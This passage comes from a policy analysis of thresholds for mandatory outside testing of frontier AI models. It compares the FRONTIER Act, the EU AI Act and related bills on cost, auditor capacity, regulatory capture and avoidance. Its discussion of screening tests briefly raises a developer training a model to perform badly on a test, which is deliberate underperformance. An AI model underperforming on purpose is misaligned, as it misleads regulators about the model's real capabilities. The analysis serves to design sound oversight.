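An adequacy assessment would take more of senior managers' time. At least twice a year, the company would receive a report and have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems. The assessor would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough, and the company would have to send a summary to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the original report. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the assessor would have to file an extra report within seven days, and the company would then have seven days to respond.

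Evaluators need access to the model, often with some safeguards switched off, and enough computing power to run it. Some may also need a place to work. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Anthropic plans to give a team of outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops.

Homewood and colleagues list security risks, extra cost and damage to a company's reputation as burdens of compliance reviews. They think practices from other industries can reduce all three. But some security precautions raise the cost. An auditor who can read documents only at the company's offices and can't copy them will need more time, which the company will pay for.

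Delaying a release can cost a company more than the testing itself. According to an argument Willison (2026) posted in June, laboratories earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If a model would earn $1.2 billion in its first four months, each week of delay postpones about $70 million in sales, some of which the company may never recover. This cost is a concern for tests that a model must pass before release. The FRONTIER Act's audits and assessments, however, follow their own schedule, so a company can release a model while one is under way.

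### What testing costs

There seems to be no good public estimate of the cost of a yearly compliance audit or an adequacy assessment of a frontier developer. The nearest figure comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), a memo from the non-profit The Future Society. It estimated that complying with a draft of the EU AI Act would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model, for models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. For a model that cost $100 million, that would be between $70,000 and $1.34 million.

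The memo estimated the cost of the strictest set of duties then under discussion, using assumptions it describes as very conservative. But it dates from December 2023, before the EU had settled the law, and it doesn't show what outside testing alone would cost because it covers all the duties in that draft. The Future Society also used the result to argue for stricter rules.

The European Commission's 2021 estimates are even less useful here because they cover systems such as software that sorts job applications, which takes far less work to check than a frontier laboratory. The Commission put compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

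An analysis by the think tank AEI of what AI legislation might cost in the United States calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours required by two sets of rules, neither of which requires outside testing of frontier models. Such answers may help a company plan, but they are still guesses.

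Evaluators' own accounts and developers' past payments are poor guides to what a commercial auditor would charge, because some of the best-known evaluators are non-profits funded by donations. By 2025, for example, METR had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies gave it free access to models.

A hypothetical budget can illustrate how the burden changes with a company's size. Suppose a compliance audit takes six outside auditors four months, at $40,000 per person per month, for a cost of $960,000. The company's staff spend ten person-months on it, at $50,000 per person-month, which adds $500,000. Legal advice and a secure room for the auditors cost another $540,000, bringing the total to $2 million.

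| Annual revenue | Cost of the audit | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 million | 4% |
| $500 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | $2 million | 0.04% |

If every audit cost the same, the smallest company would pay a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest. A bigger company's audit would probably cost more, because it has more models and staff to examine. Even if a company with $5 billion in revenue paid $17 million for twelve assessors to work all year, including the company's own staff and security costs, that would be only about 0.35 per cent of its revenue.

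An audit is a smaller burden on a young laboratory than it appears when measured against revenue. A company that barely meets the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for a large developer averages about $17 million a year in revenue, so a $2 million audit would take 12 per cent of it. But to qualify, the company must also have spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would be at most 0.6 per cent of that.

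Compliance costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by LawAI, predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile reports and monitor for incidents. That would mostly reduce routine work. An assessor would still have to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, and someone would have to check the AI system's work, especially if the audited company had built it.

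### Lighter duties for smaller developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must first publish reports, then undergo a yearly compliance audit as it grows, and later an adequacy assessment as well. King compares the two reviews to grading an essay. A teacher can see at a glance whether a student fully answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer.

Brundage and colleagues vary the depth of the examination rather than the kind of review. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. A law could apply these levels within a tier, giving a company that has just become large a shorter audit than one about to become very large. Under the July text, a company's AI spending can grow tenfold between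 those two points without changing its duties.

The EU's Code of Practice has no such tiers, since the same compute cutoff applies to everyone, but small and medium-sized companies that sign it can ask the EU's AI Office for help. EU law generally defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of no more than €50 million. A company that small could barely afford to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, but if it did, it would still have to get an outside evaluation.

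The Code's more important relief is its exception for a model about as safe as one that has already gone through its process. This spares evaluators from testing nearly identical models, which a threshold based on company size cannot do. But the developer has to show that the two models are similar, and it knows its own earlier models much better than a competitor's. The exception may therefore be easier to use for an established company with several tested models than for a newcomer with its first.

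### Ninety days to comply

A developer that becomes large once the regime is running has 90 days to meet its new duties. Suppose a laboratory founded in 2027 has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the start of 2029 it has earned $60 million in total and spent $900 million on AI, and it is spending another $50 million a month. Its spending reaches $1 billion at the end of February, so it becomes a large developer on 1 March and has until 30 May to comply.

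By then, the laboratory must have published a safety framework, hired an auditor and registered with the Commerce Department. If it misses the registration deadline, it is barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model and faces a penalty of $10,000 a day. The penalty for failing to hire an auditor is up to $1 million a day, so two days of penalties could equal the cost of the hypothetical audit above.

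The bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the first audit. This is sensible, because an auditor would have little to check a month after the laboratory published its framework. The laboratory could also prepare in advance, since its budget would show roughly when its spending would reach $1 billion.

The bigger difficulty is finding an auditor. The EU's Code excuses a company that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, but the July text's audit duty has no such exception. A company that becomes very large some years after adequacy assessments begin gets only 90 days, even if every licensed organisation is fully booked by then. Congress could fix both problems by extending the deadline for a company that shows it asked every suitable auditor and none was available.

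### How many developers evaluators can handle

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) writes that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". By a looser count, based on the outside testers that companies name in reports on their models, perhaps ten to twenty organisations have tested frontier models before or around their release. They include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as the British and American government institutes. Many specialise in one area of risk, such as biology or hacking, so probably only a handful could lead an assessment of a whole company. That is a guess, because nobody keeps a register.

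Experience with the deeper work is even scarcer. Brundage and colleagues find that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of confidential information. Accounting firms know how to audit a company's internal controls, but they would have to hire people who understand the models.

This shortage limits how much testing a threshold can require. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI. For a rough calculation, suppose there are 300, and a third are available for compulsory work while the rest do research or work for governments. Those 100 people can supply 1,200 person-months a year. That is enough for 50 of the compliance audits in the invented budget, at 24 person-months each, or about eight teams of twelve assessors working all year, at 144 person-months each.

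| Requirement | Person-months a year |
|---|---|
| Adequacy assessments for 5 very large developers | 720 |
| Compliance audits for the same 5 and 15 other large developers | 480 |
| Total | 1,200 |

With these assumptions, evaluators could just about serve 20 developers under the FRONTIER Act's tiers. If Congress required adequacy assessments for all 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the assessments would take 1,728 person-months, more than the whole supply. Requiring tests of every new model would cause a similar problem. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. At 24 person-months each, testing them would take 1,152 person-months and leave almost no evaluators for other work.

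Better pay would attract more people, but training them takes time, and demand may rise before they are ready. Audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report annually on whether licensed assessors can meet demand. Amuse on X objects that the report would come too late to build capacity before the duty starts. The report also wouldn't have to cover compliance auditors, who need no licence, although many more companies would have to hire one.

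A small market also creates conflicts of interest. An assessor with three clients, all paying similar fees, loses a third of its income if one leaves. The July text bans payment that depends on the result of a compliance audit, but a company can still choose another auditor next year. Rotating assessors is a standard remedy, but it achieves little when there are only three or four, and they will often have hired staff from the laboratories they examine. The bill would let licensed assessors subcontract specialised work. That would spread scarce expertise, but several assessors might then rely on the same small group of biologists, which would make their findings less independent than they appear.

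*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December panel where Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said his colleagues were weighing mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. One solution is for a regulator to assign the auditor and collect the fee. The company would still pay, but it couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

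### Whether the rules protect large laboratories

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in a post of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

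By April 2026 he had conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. He still objected that regulation would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. In August he added that a regulatory agency, which he called a "DMV for AI", would make models wait in long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

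Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied to the charge of regulatory capture in a long post on X on 15 August (Ma, 2026). *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises his argument that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. As evidence, Amodei pointed to exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or training budget, and for less capable models.

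Other large laboratories also back such rules. In September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that an OpenAI executive supported a plan to require outside reviews. This fits Sacks's theory, but it also fits the simpler theory that a company that already pays for testing wants its rivals to do the same. Whether a particular rule hurts small companies depends on its thresholds, not on companies' motives for supporting it.

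Amodei's reply is convincing for companies well below the threshold. A start-up that adapts a downloaded model does not have to pay for an audit, but its largest competitors do. The laboratory in the earlier example, which became a large developer in March 2029, is a harder case because it earns about $40 million a year and its exemption has just ended.

A $2 million audit would cost a company with $40 million in revenue 5 per cent of that revenue, but only about 0.3 per cent of the $600 million a year it spends on AI. An investor willing to fund the rest of that spending would probably not refuse to fund the audit. If Sacks means that the price of an audit is a barrier new companies couldn't overcome, his claim therefore looks wrong.

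The shortage of auditors strengthens his argument. If the largest developers have already booked the best auditors for the year, the laboratory might not find one by 30 May, however much money it has. Khan makes the related point that the audit and testing requirements in OpenAI's proposal work as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. Amuse on X wants assessors to publish their waiting times and companies to be able to take valid evidence to a new assessor, so that they don't have to repeat a year of work. Both ideas would help this laboratory more than a higher threshold, which would only postpone the problem.

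The details of a law matter more than which company supports it. The FRONTIER Act would cover this laboratory, but Anthropic's framework would not.

Size thresholds don't stop large laboratories from influencing what the auditors check, which is another kind of capture. Khan warns that if government evaluators develop their methods together with the companies they measure, those companies will shape what counts as dangerous, even under a neutral law. A newcomer with an unusual approach to safety could then fail a standard based on its rivals' practices. Khan recommends taking advice from industry but publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

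### Private or government testers

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The clearances matter because testers may need to compare a model's answers with classified research to find out whether it can help build a biological weapon.

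On 10 November 2026 Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. Developers could generally release a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

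Sacks's warning about queues applies more to this bill than to the FRONTIER Act, because a model would have to wait for the result, though the wait would be limited. If the regulations covered models above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median forecast of about 34 new models in 2028 would mean roughly three reviews under way at any time, or six if every review needed the extension. Reviews of modified models would add to that.

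Khan also sees a case for government testing. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials to do themselves, as with security checks on cloud services. There are about five frontier laboratories, so officials could do the testing themselves, perhaps sooner than a new private industry could, and without taking fees from the companies they examined.

King prefers a private market of licensed assessors, supervised by the government. He expects the assessors to attract engineers from AI companies and experts from insurance, and to compete for clients on reputation. Competition could also push them to be fast and lenient, because their clients are the companies they assess. King relies on the Commerce Department to revoke the licences of assessors that do shoddy work, so his approach needs skilled officials too.

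Government testers would have to hire from the same few hundred people, usually at lower pay. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that develops tests for AI models. Khan thinks salaries and secure facilities for classified work would strain that budget more than computing power would, because running tests on a finished model is fairly cheap.

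Government staff could run the tests that need classified knowledge, while private auditors could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, which takes a lot of time but little classified knowledge. Gottheimer himself sees some use for outside testers.

Under his bill, a developer may release a model if the government doesn't finish reviewing it in time. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let through models it had not finished examining, and more private auditors wouldn't fix this weakness. Khan criticises a similar rule in OpenAI's proposal and suggests either funding the evaluator well enough to meet its deadlines or giving it a limited extension when it misses one.

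## Revising the thresholds and preventing avoidance

The thresholds in a testing law will need revising as training gets cheaper and companies grow. Lawmakers can let an official update them, keep that power for themselves, or add another way to cover dangerous models that the thresholds miss. They also need clauses covering developers who arrange their work to stay just outside the law's scope.

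### Who can change the numbers

| Law or proposal | Who can change the thresholds | How often someone must review them | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | When needed to reflect the state of the art | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, advised by a state department | Every year | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | At least every two years | Up only |
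| Anthropic's framework | Not specified | At least every year | Not specified |
| ARI's blueprint | The regulator | On a fixed cycle of unspecified length | Up or down |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 cutoff when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months.

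California's SB 53 leaves changes to its thresholds to the legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. New York's law creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that will also report yearly.

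The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

Anthropic wants a government agency to review its criteria with input from industry, academia and civil society, but doesn't say whether the agency could change them itself. ARI's whole blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so legislators would have to revisit the thresholds.

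### Raising but not lowering

A power to raise the thresholds but not lower them gives developers certainty. A company planning a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP for 2029 would know that no regulation could bring that model under the FRONTIER Act. Only Congress could do that, and the company would probably have some warning.

This limit also restrains officials. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer that believes this will not want an official to be able to lower the cutoff to 7 × 10^25 the week after it has trained a model with 8 × 10^25.

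The main objection to raising the compute cutoff is that dangerous abilities take less compute to build over time. If the compute required falls threefold each year, an ability will need about a ninth as much in two years, when the first review may only just be due. A higher cutoff would leave more models with that ability below it.

The bill's criteria conflict with the upward-only rule. The official must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking algorithmic progress into account. Suppose the official finds in 2029 that models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon. The criteria would then require a cutoff below that figure, but the official could only decide against an increase and ask Congress to act. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on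 preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will struggle with AI policy even after they take over Congress, because legislation moves much more slowly than the technology.

Any new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after the official published the final regulation. Such a delay usually gives newly covered companies time to prepare, but raising a threshold covers no new companies, so the clause would make more sense if the bill also allowed the official to lower thresholds. It is also unclear whether the official could later reverse a mistaken increase.

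A power only to raise the threshold is riskier when federal law overrides state law, as it would under the July text. If the official raised the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, developers whose models fell below it would lose their federal duties, and states might be unable to replace them. ARI also objected that this restriction on states had no expiry date. Trahan's November outline, which Broadband Breakfast describes as a federal floor, would let stronger state laws cover some developers that a high federal threshold left out.

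Congress could allow reductions within limits. For example, it could let the official move the compute cutoff anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, but require published evidence and 180 days' notice for a reduction, and let developers challenge it in court. Anthropic asks for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards of this general kind on an agency's rulemaking. Developers would lose some certainty, but they would know the lowest value the cutoff could take. That loss seems justified because the official could respond when developing a dangerous ability starts to take much less compute.

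### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold still covers dangerous models as they become cheaper to develop. A model that can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself crosses the threshold however little compute its developer used. Anthropic acknowledges that introducing such a threshold may make sense as dangerous models come to need less compute. ARI goes further and says the regulator should eventually adopt a "workable capabilities-based definition" with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

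The US government has already responded to a model's capabilities, rather than its training compute, without a statutory threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered a form of government review before release, but the executive order it issued in June made participation voluntary.

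A capability threshold can replace a compute cutoff or serve as a backstop to it, so that meeting either one triggers third-party testing. Of the invented models introduced earlier, Birch is harmless, and Cedar is dangerous but used less compute. A compute cutoff set between them would cover Birch and miss Cedar. Replacing the cutoff with an accurate capability test would cover Cedar and exempt Birch, while adding the test as a backstop would cover both. The backstop is safer while capability tests are unreliable, because outsiders would still examine a very large model whose dangerous abilities the first tests had missed.

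Both versions are circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it.

A short screening test can make it manageable to evaluate models below the compute cutoff. Suppose there are 100 such models, ten of them dangerous. An automated test of each model's knowledge of pathogens and hacking takes half a person-month and flags nine of the dangerous models and nine of the 90 harmless ones. Evaluators then examine those 18 models fully, at 24 person-months each.

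| Approach | Person-months | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test no model below the cutoff | 0 | 10 |
| Screen all 100, then examine 18 | 482 | 1 |
| Examine all 100 | 2,400 | 0, if the full evaluation is perfect |

These figures are invented, and a real screening test could do much worse. A developer might train its model to do badly on the test, so the regulator would need to keep some questions secret and change them often. A model might also be dangerous only when someone connects it to other software. The test should therefore let the model use the tools its customers would have.

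Another option is to rely on developers' own tests. The July FRONTIER Act would already require large developers to name the risk thresholds they use and check whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Congress could also require smaller developers to notify the government if they found certain dangerous capabilities in a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that basing coverage on known dangers can reward developers for not looking for them. Requiring a short list of tests for every model above, say, 10^25 FLOP would reduce that incentive.

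Incidents and whistleblowers can reveal dangers that a developer has missed or hidden. In ARI's blueprint, either can trigger an extra examination of a developer the law already covers. The same triggers could work for developers below the thresholds, although an incident may reveal the danger too late.

A third possibility is to let an official designate a particular model. CSIS notes that the EU can do this for models below its compute cutoff. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

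A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. This protects a developer whose model seemed capable when it was designated but turned out to be harmless, though six months is a long time for a small company to carry unnecessary duties. Designation also works only if the Commission notices the model, and the Commission's evaluation unit is small. A screening test for all models above a lower compute cutoff would help such a unit decide which models to examine first.

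### Ways around a threshold

Most worries about developers avoiding AI thresholds are conjecture, but companies have avoided similar rules. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data transfer between chips. By November, Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 with data transfer slow enough to fall outside the restrictions. A year later, the government dropped the transfer-speed condition, which brought the A800 under the restrictions. Officials could respond this way only because they had the power to tighten the rules as well as relax them.

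A developer could avoid a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP by stopping training at 9.5 × 10^25. This 5 per cent cut would make hardly any difference to the model's capabilities, although Heim and Koessler argue that cutting compute produces a weaker model. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 with less than 10^26 FLOP, but this isn't evidence of avoidance, since the company had commercial reasons to build a more efficient model. The best response to this tactic is to let the regulator designate models below the cutoff, so that it can cover a model at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP without changing the cutoff for everyone else.

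**Splitting the training.** Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to a new company, which trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the new company would be a frontier developer, because the bill counts both the original training and later modifications. But if the new company had no revenue, it would not need outside review. The bill's affiliate rules would add the first company's revenue to the new company's if the two were under common control, but not if they were independent and had only a contract between them.

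A stronger clause would treat companies that train a model under a joint plan as one developer. The July text would help regulators trace owners by requiring privately held large developers to name anyone who owns at least 5 per cent or did so in the past five years. Extending this duty to every frontier developer would help more, because it would also cover companies that split up their training to avoid counting as large.

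A developer could also sell a finished model to an unrelated company. The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a buyer that only ran the model might have no duties. A clause passing the duties to any company that takes over the model would solve this.

A company might try to stay below the cutoff by reporting only the compute from pre-training, although both the EU guidelines and the July FRONTIER Act count later stages. The bill bans knowingly false statements in the report that a frontier developer publishes with each new model. Omitted compute would still be hard to detect, because a company that claims to be below the cutoff doesn't publish that report. A law could require a signed compute statement from any developer whose largest model exceeded, say, a third of the cutoff, with penalties for false figures. For a cutoff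 of 10^26 FLOP, the requirement would apply above about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company can delay sales of its best model and use it in-house for research or trading. Safe Superintelligence is delaying sales, but nothing suggests it is doing so to avoid regulation. ARI would count internal use as deployment, so its safety standards and outside examinations would apply before any sale.

Removing the revenue condition would also stop a company from avoiding outside review by delaying sales. Nat Purser's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, goes further and supports requiring audits for all frontier AI developers, according to AP. That would leave no company-size test to avoid.

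### Developers in other countries

A US company would gain little under the July FRONTIER Act by moving a training run abroad. The bill covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", wherever they train their models. A foreign developer that sells access to American customers would probably meet that description too.

The spending test is less clear for foreign companies. It counts only AI costs "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce usually means commerce between the United States and other countries, so a Chinese company that pays Chinese engineers and rents Chinese data centres might argue that most of its spending doesn't count. Congress could prevent this argument by counting worldwide spending.

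The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but a company can avoid such a law by staying out of the market. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Reports linked that decision to data protection rules, so it is evidence that companies withhold models from a market, but not that the compute cutoff causes them to do so.

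Enforcement is harder when a foreign developer has no staff or property in the country. American regulators could fine a company in Beijing but might never collect the money. Americans can download an open-weight model even if its developer sells nothing in the United States. DeepSeek and Z.ai already publish such models, although they are Chinese companies, not American ones that moved abroad to escape regulation.

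One partial remedy would be a law forbidding American cloud companies to host a foreign model above the compute cutoff until an independent evaluator had examined it, though people could still run the model on their own computers. Government testers can also examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. They can find dangerous abilities this way, but they can't audit the developer's security or learn about models it uses only internally.

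### When the duties begin

Different laws and bills impose their duties at different points in a model's life.

| Starting point | Example | Main risks before then |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or training | The EU's duty to notify the Commission | Theft of research |
| Before internal use | Government testing under the SAFE AI Act | Theft of the model during training |
| Before release | Government testing under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Theft, and accidents when the company tests or uses the model |
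| A regular schedule | Compliance audits under the FRONTIER Act | The same risks, and misuse by customers between audits |

The wording matters even for a duty that starts with training. The July FRONTIER Act covers a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore argue that its model is not a frontier model until training passes that threshold.

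Suppose a developer already meets the size tests for a large developer and starts its first frontier training run on 1 January 2029. The run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate and ends on 30 June. If the developer is covered from the start, its safety framework, including its plan to protect the model from theft, is due 90 days later, on 1 April. If it is covered only once the run passes 10^26 FLOP, around 1 April, the framework isn't due until the last day of training. ARI's definition avoids this uncertainty about when coverage begins by including models in training that their developers intend to train to 10^26 FLOP. California's law also takes the developer's intent into account.

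A test before release is a stronger check on public access. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would back its test with steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent step. ARI criticizes the act for leaving the decision to release a risky model to a developer with a strong incentive to go ahead, even though the government could step in afterwards.

Even a test before release can come too late. A duty that starts at release would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would not have covered it either, because the bill leaves out unreleased models and, according to Broadband Breakfast, counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

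The July FRONTIER Act is broader here. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not it had released the model. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. These reports would help officials respond, but the reporting rules wouldn't require a developer to contain a model before testing it. Kelley reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought containment provisions, which could address this if Congress added them.

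New laws usually give companies a grace period to write frameworks and hire auditors. Anthropic's framework allows six months, and the July FRONTIER Act allows a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 23 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027. If a law with a one-year grace period passed at the start of that year, developers could release all of these models before they had to hire an auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would still have to publish a basic report with each one.

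A developer might also rush to release a model before a law takes effect. Under the July text, the developer would avoid the basic report until it released a substantially modified version. It would still face the audit, because the bill covers anyone who has ever trained a frontier model, and a large developer's safety framework must apply to all its frontier models. A law that required only a pre-release test would be easier to avoid this way unless it also covered models already on the market.
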